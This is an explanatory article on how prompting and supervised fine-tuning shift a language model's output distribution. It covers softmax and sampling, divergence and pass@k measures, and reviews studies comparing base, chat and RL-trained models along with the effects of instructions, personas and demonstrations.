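# How Prompting and Supervised Fine-Tuning Change a Language Model's Output Distribution

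## How a language model assigns probabilities, and what prompts and fine-tuning do to them

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. After the words "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability and "seven" a very low one. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers by drawing one small piece of text at a time according to such probabilities. A model's output distribution for an input is the set of probabilities it assigns to all the continuations of that input.

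A model's original output distribution is often not the one its users want. They may need answers in a fixed format, answers in a hospital's vocabulary, or more correct answers. In *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025) describe changing the prompt and changing the parameters as the two main ways to get new information into a model. A prompt is text placed before the model's answer. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the model, often billions of them, that training sets. Prompting leaves these weights fixed. Supervised fine-tuning changes them by training the model further on example answers, so the same prompt can then produce a different distribution. Both methods change the output distribution, and someone who sees only a few answers may be unable to tell which method produced them.

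### From tokens to probabilities

Models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt oss* models have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, including special ones for the format of a conversation. At each step the model takes in all the tokens so far and computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be positive or negative and need not add up to anything in particular. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

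p(token k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of token k, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Taking the exponential makes every number positive, and dividing by the sum makes them add up to 1. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%.

That covers a single token. For a whole answer, the chain rule of probability multiplies the steps together. If x is the input and the answer y consists of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to the last, then

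p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

or, more briefly, the product over all positions t of p(yₜ | x, y_before_t). The vertical bar means "given". One of the tokens has to mark the end of the text. Without it, as *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) points out, the probabilities of all possible strings would not sum to 1.

The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as an answer gets longer. A 500-token answer in which each token has a probability of 0.9 has a total probability of about 1 in 10²³, so the model will practically never write it again word for word. The combined probability of all the strings that amount to the same answer therefore usually matters more than the probability of one exact string. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, use the example of a coin toss, where "heads" and "the coin landed on heads" report the same outcome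 and divide its probability between them. The probability of a single string is also divided among the different ways to split it into tokens. A word has one standard split, but the model could also produce it in smaller pieces, and *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) notes that a softmax leaves some probability, typically small, on every one of these nonstandard splits.

### Sampling and temperature

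To write an answer, the software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws the end marker. This process, called sampling, is why the same question can get a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next.

The person running the model can sharpen or flatten the distribution with a setting called temperature, which divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. In the earlier three-token example, the first token has a probability of 66.5% at T = 1, 86.7% at T = 0.5 and 50.6% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the software picks the most likely token every time. Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens, for instance by allowing only the 40 most likely at each step. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) attributes the need for such cut-offs to the softmax, which gives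 every word in the vocabulary some probability, however unsuitable the word.

Temperature and cut-offs change a model's answers even when the prompt and weights stay the same, so they can distort a comparison. If someone tests a fine-tuned model at a low temperature and the original at a high one, part of the difference will come from the temperature. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes both settings in its definition of a model's success rate and matches them when comparing models.

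### Base models and chat models

The first and largest stage of building a language model is pretraining, in which developers train the model to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. In Wagner and Abend's terms, this is distribution estimation. The training moves the model's probabilities towards how often each continuation occurs in the data. A model with only this training is a base model.

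Predicting text well takes more than word statistics. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a page that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. To continue it accurately, a model has to do the multiplication. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes the many other techniques of modern AI as mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence created by learning to predict text. Base models' predictions have also begun to improve faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a base model predicts unseen text. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Findings about what prompts can draw from base models therefore apply to the particular models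 studied and can quickly become outdated.

A base model continues documents. If the input is an exam question, the most likely continuation may be an answer or the next question on the exam. A chat model has been trained further to respond as an assistant. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses, then add reinforcement learning (RL), which trains the model on its own answers by rewarding the good ones.

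The two kinds of model have different targets, which Wagner and Abend illustrate with a sentence that breaks off after "The keys to the cabinet". A model that continues the sentence should produce "is" and "are" about as often as writers do. If a user instead asks which word is most likely to come next, the best response is always the more common word, so nearly all the probability should be on it. A narrow output distribution can therefore be right for a model that answers questions. For the same reason, we should not read token probabilities as beliefs about the world. A model asked to predict the toss of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time does best by always answering "heads", so it gives that word a probability of 100% even though the coin's chance of landing heads is 60%.

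*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compares seven base models with their tuned versions at writing the human side of real conversations. On a scale from 0 to 1 for similarity to what people had written, the larger base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on three collections of text, and the tuned versions scored substantially lower. In one travel-planning task, the simulated user had a private list of wishes. When greeted and asked how they were, the human and the base model both replied briefly that they were well, while the tuned model immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Some of the gap may come from the inputs, since the base models saw only the conversation while the tuned ones also got an instruction to play the user. The tuned versions had also been through more than supervised fine-tuning,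 so the result does not show what that stage does alone.

A base model can act roughly like an assistant without further training. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 method in which researchers placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. The model was still only predicting text, but it continued with a helpful reply because that was the most likely continuation of the document.

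### The two operations

Write θ for the weights of a model, so that its output distribution is p(y | x; θ). Prompting adds a text c to the input and puts

p(y | c, x; θ)

in place of the old distribution. Every weight keeps its value. The prompt can be an instruction, a document or a set of demonstrations, which are example inputs paired with good answers. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) names the resulting movement "prompt shift" and studies it with very small changes: adding the sentence "Let's think step by step.", repeating the question, or doing both. For each model, the old and new inputs define two different distributions that a researcher can compare directly.

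Fine-tuning leaves the input alone and changes the weights, which gives

p(y | x; θ′)

where θ′ is the outcome of training that starts from θ and raises the probability of the example answers. According to the lecture notes of Stanford CS324, a course on large language models, developers usually take steps at least ten times smaller than in pretraining, and far fewer of them. So the phrase "a fixed model" is strictly true only of prompting. When people use it of fine-tuning, they mean a fixed starting point. This has a practical side. A prompt affects only the inputs that carry it, and its effect ends when the user deletes it. New weights can alter the answer to any input at all, including inputs that nobody thought to check.

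Some methods are hard to classify as either prompting or fine-tuning. An adapter, of which LoRA is the best-known type, is a small set of added weights that developers train while the original weights stay fixed. It counts as fine-tuning here because it changes the network that computes the probabilities. A soft prompt is a sequence of trained vectors placed before the input, in positions that word vectors would normally occupy. Although users can't type one, it counts as prompting because the model's own weights don't change.

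Prompting and fine-tuning can also be combined. A fine-tuned model still takes a prompt, as *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) observes, so the distribution in daily use is often p(y | c, x; θ′), which reflects both changes. The same work describes prompting as a search within the set of behaviours that a fixed model can reach, and fine-tuning as a change to that set. This distinction is useful if "reach" has a definite meaning, but the softmax makes "reach" harder to define than it looks.

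### What a model "cannot" say

An exponential is never zero. As long as the logits are finite and no cut-off applies, the softmax gives every token some probability at every step, and therefore gives some probability to every finite string. In this literal sense any language model can produce a proof of any provable theorem, and so can a program that picks tokens blindly. The statement "the model cannot say this" has to mean something else, namely that the string, or the whole class of strings that would serve, is too rare ever to turn up in a sample. (With a cut-off the word can be literally true. If the software allows 40 tokens at each step, an answer that needs the 41st is impossible.)

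Wu and colleagues make the practical sense exact. For a given question, let s be the probability that one sampled answer is correct, added up over all correct answers. The question counts as accessible if s lies above some chosen threshold. In n independent samples, the chance of seeing at least one correct answer is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If s is one in a thousand, a thousand samples will include at least one correct answer 63% of the time. If s is one in a million, that falls to about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, successes much rarer than 1/n won't show up in n samples, so every claim that a model cannot do something depends on how many samples were drawn, even if that number isn't reported.

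Their results include a puzzle about counting animals' legs, on which a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters was right 4% of the time on a single try. If the model had had that same 4% chance on every question, 1,024 tries per question would have solved practically all of them, but they solved only 40%. The average combined questions where the model had a modest chance with questions where its chance was probably below about 0.3%, the usual statistical bound after a thousand failures. Under this definition, a prompt or a round of training can raise an answer's probability above the threshold, and an observer would see a new ability appear even though that probability had never been zero.

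### Two solvers in one model

A small invented example shows how the two operations can differ in what they achieve. Suppose that a model answers mathematics questions in two manners, both picked up from its training text. In 10% of its answers it writes like a careful solver, who is right 60% of the time. In the other 90% it writes like a hurried one, who is right 10% of the time. Its score on a single sampled answer is

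0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.15

or 15%. Now someone adds a prompt, perhaps the heading of a textbook's chapter of solutions, that is 20 times likelier to precede careful text than hurried text. Before the prompt, the odds of careful against hurried were 1 to 9. The prompt multiplies them by 20, which makes them 20 to 9, and the careful share becomes 20/29, or 69%. The score rises to 44.5%, almost three times what it was, and neither solver has become any better at mathematics.

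| How many times likelier the prompt is before careful text | Careful share | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help) | 10% | 15% |
| 20 | 69% | 44.5% |
| 200 | 95.7% | 57.8% |
| 2,000 | 99.6% | 59.8% |

Stronger prompts can raise the score towards 60% but not above it, because the score is always a weighted average of 60% and 10%. A badly chosen prompt can lower it towards 10%.

Fine-tuning can shift the shares too, and if it does only that, the same ceiling applies. But it can also change the solver. If training raises the careful solver's accuracy from 60% to 80% and its share of the answers to 90%, the score rises to 73%, which no prompt in the example could reach. Below the ceiling, you can't tell from the score alone whether the solver changed. A score of about 55% could come from the old careful solver with a 90% share or from a careful solver improved to 75% with a 69% share.

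The picture of several writers inside one model has a serious literature behind it. Kang and colleagues describe a base model as a mixture over the people who might have written the text, with the probability of an utterance u in a context c given by

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

where z stands for the author's state of mind, goals and beliefs. The second factor is the share of each kind of author, and the first is what such an author would write. The Bayesian theory of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from demonstrations in the prompt, rests on a similar idea. Marks and colleagues extend the picture to training, which in their view mostly selects and refines a character the model could already simulate. They cite experiments in which the same internal markers of traits such as sycophancy moved whether the trait entered through a prompt or through training data.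 They are unsure how complete the account is, and they add that the features researchers can interpret may be disproportionately the ones left over from pretraining.

The example with two solvers is a simplification. Its 60% ceiling holds only if a prompt changes which solver is writing but not what that solver writes. In the formula, the context appears in both factors, so a prompt can change both. A prompt that supplies a forgotten theorem could raise the careful solver's score above 60%, and one that contains the full solution could raise it close to 100%. Real models also don't contain two distinct solvers, and fine-tuning may in many cases do little more than a good prompt would. Experiments are needed to determine how closely real prompts and training runs follow the example, and the answer may differ between tasks.

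## Measuring how far the output distribution has moved

Testing the picture of two solvers on real models requires measuring how far a distribution has moved. Some measures compare all the probabilities at one position in a text. Others use only the most likely token or the number of correct answers. A change that looks large on one measure can fail to show up on another.

### Comparing the probabilities at one position

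Take a vocabulary of three tokens. Before some change, a model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Afterwards it gives them 0.46, 0.22 and 0.32. The most common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₖ P(k) log (P(k) / Q(k))

For each token k, we take the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities, then average these logarithms using the probabilities in P as weights. Logarithms to base 2 give an answer in bits, and natural logarithms give one in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For the three tokens,

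KL(new ‖ old) = 0.46 log₂(0.46/0.70) + 0.22 log₂(0.22/0.20) + 0.32 log₂(0.32/0.10) = 0.29 bits

KL(old ‖ new) = 0.70 log₂(0.70/0.46) + 0.20 log₂(0.20/0.22) + 0.10 log₂(0.10/0.32) = 0.23 bits

KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The two directions differ here because KL(new ‖ old) weights the third token's rise from 0.10 to 0.32 by the new probability, while KL(old ‖ new) weights it by the old one. In general, KL(new ‖ old) becomes very large when the changed model often produces something the original almost never produced, and KL(old ‖ new) does when the changed model has stopped producing something the original often produced. Anyone who reports a KL divergence should therefore give its direction.

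The Jensen–Shannon divergence, or JS divergence, removes the direction by comparing each distribution with the midpoint between them, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence for the three tokens is 0.06 bits, and its maximum is 1 bit. The Qwen Pilot Team (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, preferred it to KL because it is symmetric, its upper limit stops a few extreme positions from dominating an average, and it still works when a cut-off has removed some tokens, which can make KL infinite.

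A cut-off can still change the result greatly. If the software keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 70% probability, the setting the team used for its competition problems, the old distribution has one token with probability 1 and the new one has two, with probabilities 0.59 and 0.41. The JS divergence rises from 0.06 to 0.24 bits, although the cut-off doesn't change the model's own probabilities. The team repeated its analysis on the full distributions and found the same overall pattern.

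### Ranks and entropy

A simpler measure is the original model's rank for the changed model's most probable token. This is easy to interpret, but it ignores the probabilities. The table compares the change above with a more drastic one, in which the first and third tokens swap places.

| Measure | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 → 0.46, 0.22, 0.32 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 → 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| KL(new ‖ old) | 0.29 bits | 1.68 bits |
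| KL(old ‖ new) | 0.23 bits | 1.68 bits |
| JS | 0.06 bits | 0.37 bits |
| Old rank of the new top token | 1 | 3 |
| Entropy, before → after | 1.16 → 1.52 bits | 1.16 → 1.16 bits |

By rank, nothing happened in the first case, even though the third token became more than three times as likely.

The table's last row gives the entropy, which measures how spread out a single distribution is:

H(P) = −Σₖ P(k) log P(k)

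Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability and highest if all tokens are equally likely. It depends only on the set of probabilities, not on which token has which, so it stays the same when two tokens swap probabilities. A change in entropy shows that the distribution has become narrower or wider, but the distribution can also change without changing its entropy.

Entropy also depends on what a researcher counts as an outcome. Token entropy averages the formula over the positions in an answer. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) computes answer entropy by sampling many answers to the same question, grouping them by final result, and applying the formula to the groups' shares. A model that words its solution differently each time but always arrives at 12 has a high token entropy and an answer entropy of zero. The number of samples limits how high the measured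 answer entropy can be. Wu and colleagues use 32 answers per question, so their estimate cannot exceed 5 bits.

None of these entropies measures correctness. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) argues that a model can keep its token entropy high by varying plausible words that lead to invalid reasoning. Similarly, high entropy over complete answers may mostly reflect variety among wrong answers, since there are far more ways to be wrong than right. Low answer entropy can also mislead. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) grouped 256 responses per question by final answer for two small models, before and after reinforcement learning. Answer entropy fell at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the base model almost never solved. On the harder questions, the trained model often became more consistent by settling on wrong answers.

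### Counting successes

When answers are right or wrong, researchers usually report the success rate of a single sample, called pass@1, and the chance of at least one success in k samples, called pass@k. With a 2% success rate per sample, the earlier formula for repeated sampling gives

pass@100 = 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Pass@1 and pass@100 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of answering each of two questions correctly, and training raises that chance to 90% on one question and lowers it to zero on the other. The average pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, while the average pass@100 falls from 87% to 50%. This leaves a user who wants one good answer much better off, but a user who can check a hundred attempts and keep the right one worse off.

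The true success rate is unknown, so it has to be estimated from samples. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that measuring the share of correct samples, p̂, and computing 1 − (1 − p̂)ᵏ gives values that are too low on average. The result rises steeply with p̂ at first and then flattens, so underestimating the success rate lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. With a true rate of 2% and 100 samples, the method gives an average of 72% for pass@100 instead of 87%.

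The standard remedy comes from the same work. Draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. If one of ten samples is correct and k is 5, exactly half of the possible groups of five include it, so the estimate is 50%, while the obvious method gives 41%. The result for a benchmark is the average over its questions.

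An unbiased estimate can still be noisy. When n equals k, the formula gives 1 if any sample succeeded and 0 if none did, which is correct on average but imprecise for a single question. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) therefore lists two conditions: n should be reasonably large relative to k, and every sample should be an independent draw for the same prompt. It criticises evaluators who use the number of test cases for one program as n, since a program that passes several tests is still one sample.

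### Whose text to score

A model has too many possible answers to compare them all, so researchers sample some answers, run both models over the same text, and compare their next-token distributions at each position. The result depends on which model writes the text.

For KL divergence, the mathematics ties the text to the direction. *Sparse but Critical* includes a proof that the divergence between two distributions over whole answers is a sum over positions:

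KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₜ E[ KL( P(next token | text so far) ‖ Q(next token | text so far) ) ]

Here E stands for the average over texts sampled from P. Measuring KL(new ‖ old) for whole answers therefore requires text from the changed model, and measuring KL(old ‖ new) requires text from the original. The JS divergence has no equally simple sum, because its exact version needs a different weight at each position, which depends on how likely each model was to produce the text before it.

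Suppose a model answers a certain question in French once in a thousand times, and fine-tuning makes it answer in French all but once in a million times. Suppose also that the first word settles the language and that nothing else changes. Measured on text from the fine-tuned model, the difference is about 10 bits, almost all of it at the first word. After that word, the original model also continues in French, because the text so far is in French. In a 500-token answer, 499 positions therefore show no change, although almost every answer is now in another language. Measured on text from the original model, the difference is about 20 bits, because the fine-tuned model would almost never begin in English.

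Which model wrote the text matters less in some comparisons. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) scored text from both sides of several pairs of base and RL-trained models on competition mathematics. Histograms of entropy and KL per position looked nearly identical whichever model had written the text. A signed measure, log p_new − log p_old for each token in the text, did separate the two. It is positive when the trained model assigns the token a higher probability than the base model does. In the earlier three-token example, it is +1.68 bits for the third token and −0.61 for the first.

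### Chat tuning and the words it shifted

In an influential early comparison, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a chat model write its most likely answer to each of 1,000 requests. At every position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked where it ranked the chat model's token. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

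For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and its chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and 92.2% were unshifted or marginal. The team repeated the comparison on two supervised fine-tuned models, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, and reported that 5% to 7% of positions were shifted across all three pairs, slightly below the 7.8% that the Llama 2 figures imply. Most of the shifted tokens concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "sorry", while facts such as a dog's breed and weight mostly fell at unshifted positions. The differences also shrank as the answer went on. Given the opening "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could continue with a fluent answer.

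These results led the team to ask how much of the tuning a prompt could replace. Their prompt, URIAL, is 1,011 tokens long and consists of general instructions and three sample exchanges, written in the style of a polished assistant. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and ChatGPT graded safety. The Llama 2 7B base model averaged 2.90 with only a bare template around the question. It averaged 3.18 with ordinary sample exchanges and 4.33 with URIAL, while the chat version averaged 4.47. For Mistral 7B, the base model with URIAL scored 4.63 and the fine-tuned version scored 4.44.

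The study became a main support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that such tuning mostly selects a style for knowledge the base model already has. Its token counts are weaker evidence than they look, because a token whose probability rises from 10% to 70% counts as marginal if it already ranked third, and a single shifted "sorry" can turn an answer into a refusal. The URIAL scores are more direct evidence because they are based on complete answers. However, they cover small chat models from 2023, and Lin and colleagues expected that coding and mathematics might still need tuning.

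### Several answers merged into one

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) studied what happens to the variety of complete answers, which token-by-token comparisons don't show. They used Llama 2 7B, with 434 short questions on disputed topics and 50 open-ended requests for advice or information. They drew five answers per question from the base model, the chat model, and the base model with the URIAL prompt. They measured how similar two answers were by dividing the number of word stems the answers shared by the number that appeared in either.

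The base model's answers to the same disputed question had an average similarity of 0.17, and the chat model's 0.36. On the open-ended requests, similarity rose from 0.11 to 0.34. These scores alone overstate how much range the chat model lost, because much of the variety had moved from the differences between answers into each single answer. Its answers to the disputed questions averaged 412 words, against 37 for the base model. When GPT-4 sorted the answers by position, the base model's mostly argued either "yes" or "no", while many more of the chat model's presented both sides. In the study's terms, this was a shift from distributional pluralism to Overton pluralism, the presentation of several reasonable views in one response.

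Some content did disappear, but when the team compared base answers with chat answers, the missing material tended to come from base answers that GPT-4 rated as unhelpful. For these questions, a fall in diversity is a poor measure of lost information. The comparison doesn't establish whether that fall does harm elsewhere, and the team warns against extending its result to high-stakes uses.

Lake and colleagues also tried to make the base model imitate the chat model. Their most effective prompt contained the chat model's answers to similar questions and a summary of the answer to be matched. The closest of five base answers then had a similarity to the chat answer of 0.33 on the open-ended requests and 0.31 on the disputed questions. Two chat answers had an average similarity to each other of 0.34 and 0.36 respectively. This comparison favours the prompt, because it sets the best of five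 answers against an average and the summary already contained much of the content. With URIAL alone, which includes no such hints, the base model's answers to the disputed questions scored 4.00 for helpfulness, compared with 4.78 for the chat model's. Lin and colleagues had found URIAL slightly ahead on helpfulness for the same pair of models, 4.22 to 4.10, so the size of the gap depends on the questions and the grading.

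### Sparse changes after RL, dense ones after SFT

The Qwen Pilot Team, a group led from Alibaba, compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained for mathematical reasoning. Both were trained with reinforcement learning in which a program checks the final answer. One used DAPO, a method that permits fairly large updates, and the other used SimpleRL, which is more restrictive. The trained models wrote 32 answers to each problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and the team computed the JS divergence from the base model at every position.

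The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Larger changes were most common near the start of an answer. Even where the divergence exceeded 0.1, the trained model's top token was among the base model's three most likely tokens in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL.

To test whether these few changes mattered, the team generated answers with the base model but let the trained model choose the token wherever the two diverged beyond a threshold. With SimpleRL, replacing an average of 38 tokens per answer, about 4% of the text, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, which matched the trained model. With DAPO, replacing about 280 tokens, or 8% of the text, raised accuracy from 8% to over 44%. Conversely, putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into each SimpleRL answer lowered accuracy to about 8%. The replacements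 usually looked harmless to a reader, but they changed the rest of the solution.

For comparison, the team fine-tuned the same base model on 42,000 answers by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, in five passes. The change was much denser than after RL, with higher divergence throughout the answer, more positions above the 0.1 mark, and new top tokens that more often came from outside the base model's top three. The appendix also compares the weights by dividing the sum of the absolute changes by the combined size of the old and new weights. In runs with equal amounts of data and equal numbers of steps, this ratio was 0.00143 after RL and 0.00347 after SFT. For a smaller mathematics model, it was 0.00136 and 0.00944. These weight ratios support the contrast only indirectly, because large changes in weights can leave the outputs unchanged and subtle ones can shift a model's internal activity considerably,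 as Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*

### How the sparse and dense results fit together

Two of the three tuned models in Lin and colleagues' comparison had been through supervised fine-tuning, yet few of their tokens had shifted, so we can't simply conclude that reinforcement learning changes little and supervised fine-tuning changes a lot. The results differ partly because the measures do. Lin and colleagues never count a token as shifted if it moves from third place to first, while the JS divergence can be large for the same move.

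The training data probably matters more. Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct were trained to answer as assistants, and a base model given the opening of such an answer would already predict much of the rest. The Qwen Pilot Team's fine-tuned model was trained to imitate another model's long worked solutions. *Clipping Low-Probability Tokens in SFT Yields a Generalizable Initialization for RL* traces the loss of earlier knowledge in fine-tuning mainly to tokens in the examples that have low probability under the base model. These tokens require the largest changes to the model, and text from another author can contain many of them. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers, which seldom contain improbable tokens, so such tokens are seldom rewarded.

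The number of positions that change also depends on the kind of reinforcement learning, as the gap between DAPO and SimpleRL suggests. *Rebellious Student* (2026) applied the same 0.1 threshold to 30 problems that the base model found hard. GRPO, a widely used method, stayed close to the base model at most positions. RLRT, a variant built to encourage exploration, changed far more of them, so reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee sparse change.

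In all of these comparisons between sparse and dense changes, the scored text came from the tuned model, so the source of the text can't by itself explain why the results differ. Using the tuned model's text may still exaggerate the contrast, because a base model reading another model's style of reasoning is likely to be less certain at many positions. The Qwen Pilot Team acknowledges that this may have affected part of its SFT analysis. Scoring the base model's own answers as well would help show how large the effect is.

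Huan and colleagues came closer to a controlled test. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions, either by SFT on a larger model's correct solutions or by RL guided only by the final answers. KL divergence from the base model was again much higher after SFT than after RL, both on mathematics and on unrelated tasks. But the SFT model learned from another model's text and the RL model from its own, so the two runs differed in both the training method and the source of the text. Supervised fine-tuning on the base model's own correct solutions would separate these two factors. If the resulting change were sparse, the density of the earlier change would have come from the other model's text rather than from supervised fine-tuning itself.

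## Changing the outputs with a prompt

Changing a prompt takes seconds and requires no training, so people usually try it before fine-tuning. A prompt writer can choose the instructions, a role, the answer format, the demonstrations and how much reasoning the model writes before it answers. A search program can also choose the wording. Most of these additions make every request more expensive because the model has to process a longer prompt each time.

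### Instructions

An instruction raises the probability of answers that fit it. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, isolated this effect in three small models by varying only the instruction. In one experiment, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One instruction was neutral, and three others drew attention to support, conflict or missing information. For each label c, the team measured

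BiasShift(c) = P(answer c | instruction that favours c) − P(answer c | neutral instruction)

If a model answers "contradiction" for 30% of the pairs under the neutral instruction and for 45% under the one about conflict, the shift is 15 points. The team found measurable shifts in the models' judgements, but a shift isn't necessarily an improvement. A model that answers "contradiction" more often will catch more of the real contradictions even if it has become no better at telling them apart from the other pairs, and it will also mislabel more of those other pairs.

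How relevant an instruction looks can be a poor guide to its effect. In *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal vectors of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Prompts that described the task did not consistently make these vectors more useful than prompts for other tasks or strings of random words. This is weak evidence about current assistants, because the models are small and old and the study didn't measure the models' written answers.

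Instructions are most likely to be worth including when they give the model information it can't infer from the request, such as the intended reader or an exception to a rule. An instruction in the system prompt, the text an operator places before every conversation, also affects unrelated requests. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* recounts how, in May 2025, an unreviewed change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok put politically charged content into thousands of unrelated conversations.

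### Roles

Many prompts begin with a role, or persona, such as "You are a mathematician." According to a finding reported in 2026, expert personas lower scores from 71.6% to 68.0% on MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. This drop is unexpected if a model is a mixture of possible writers, because "You are a mathematician" should increase the share of mathematicians among them.

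The figures come from *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026). The 68.0% score is for the shortest personas, labels of about five tokens. Personas of about 150 tokens lowered the score further, to 66.3%. The 71.6% baseline almost matches the paper's main score for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the figures probably describe only that small model. Five of the six models in the study had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

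The scoring method also matters. The team took the most probable of the letters A, B, C and D as each answer instead of having the models write one out, and a persona could disturb those probabilities without affecting what the model knows. The results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest that this happened. With a helpful assistant persona, its score in the social sciences fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, and lost knowledge would not normally push a score below the 25% expected from guessing. The same persona lowered its score on miscellaneous subjects only from 74.2% to 68.0%.

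Personas did better where tone or caution mattered. When given a long description of a "safety monitor", a model refused 70.9% of jailbreak attempts, up from 53.2%. On open-ended tasks, where another model rated the answers, expert personas raised the ratings in five of eight categories, including writing and data extraction, and lowered them in mathematics, coding and the humanities. Each category had only ten questions, however.

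*Principled Personas* (2025) reports better results for expert roles, which helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Irrelevant personas often lowered performance. Overall, the evidence supports using a role to set the style of an answer, but not relying on one to make the answer more accurate.

### Format and wording

A format instruction moves probability between strings that express the same answer. This takes little effort and is useful when another program has to read the output. Software can also enforce a format by excluding every token that would break it, but *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* warns that this can make the model's reasoning worse. The alternative is to let the model write freely and fix the format afterwards.

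If the scoring accepts only one form of an answer, a prompt that changes the answer's format can seem to change the model's ability. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates in *Flaw or Artifact?*. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points, when they scored it by the probabilities of the answer options. The standard deviation fell to half a point when another language model judged whether the written answers were right. They conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring.

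The paper's human check shows that some of this sensitivity to wording is real. People graded answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under all 12 prompt templates. For 73% of the questions, the answer was right under every template or wrong under every template. On GPQA Diamond, which has much harder science questions, the figure was only 52%. The models always chose the most likely token, so random sampling can't explain the changes. Rewording a prompt can therefore change whether a particular user gets the right answer, even when the average score stays steady.

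Other studies also have trouble separating a model's behavior from the effects of how it is measured. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports lower accuracy on reworded questions, but the model that reworded them sometimes added or dropped information, and strict format rules caused some of the errors. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scores each answer option by its most likely paraphrase. This narrowed the gap between English and Spanish scores even for models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, so models of this size are still sensitive to how answers are phrased.

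### Demonstrations as evidence about the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, treat demonstrations as evidence about which task is under way. One of their prompts reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". In its training text, the model has seen names followed by nationalities, occupations and much else, so it has to infer which pattern applies here. If θ stands for a possible task, then

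p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | θ, prompt) p(θ | prompt) dθ

This is the earlier mixture over authors with tasks in their place. Demonstrations mainly change the second factor, the probability of each task. Write θ* for the intended task. After n demonstrations, the odds of a rival task θ against θ* are its original odds multiplied by

exp(n · rₙ(θ)), where rₙ(θ) = (1/n) log( p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*) )

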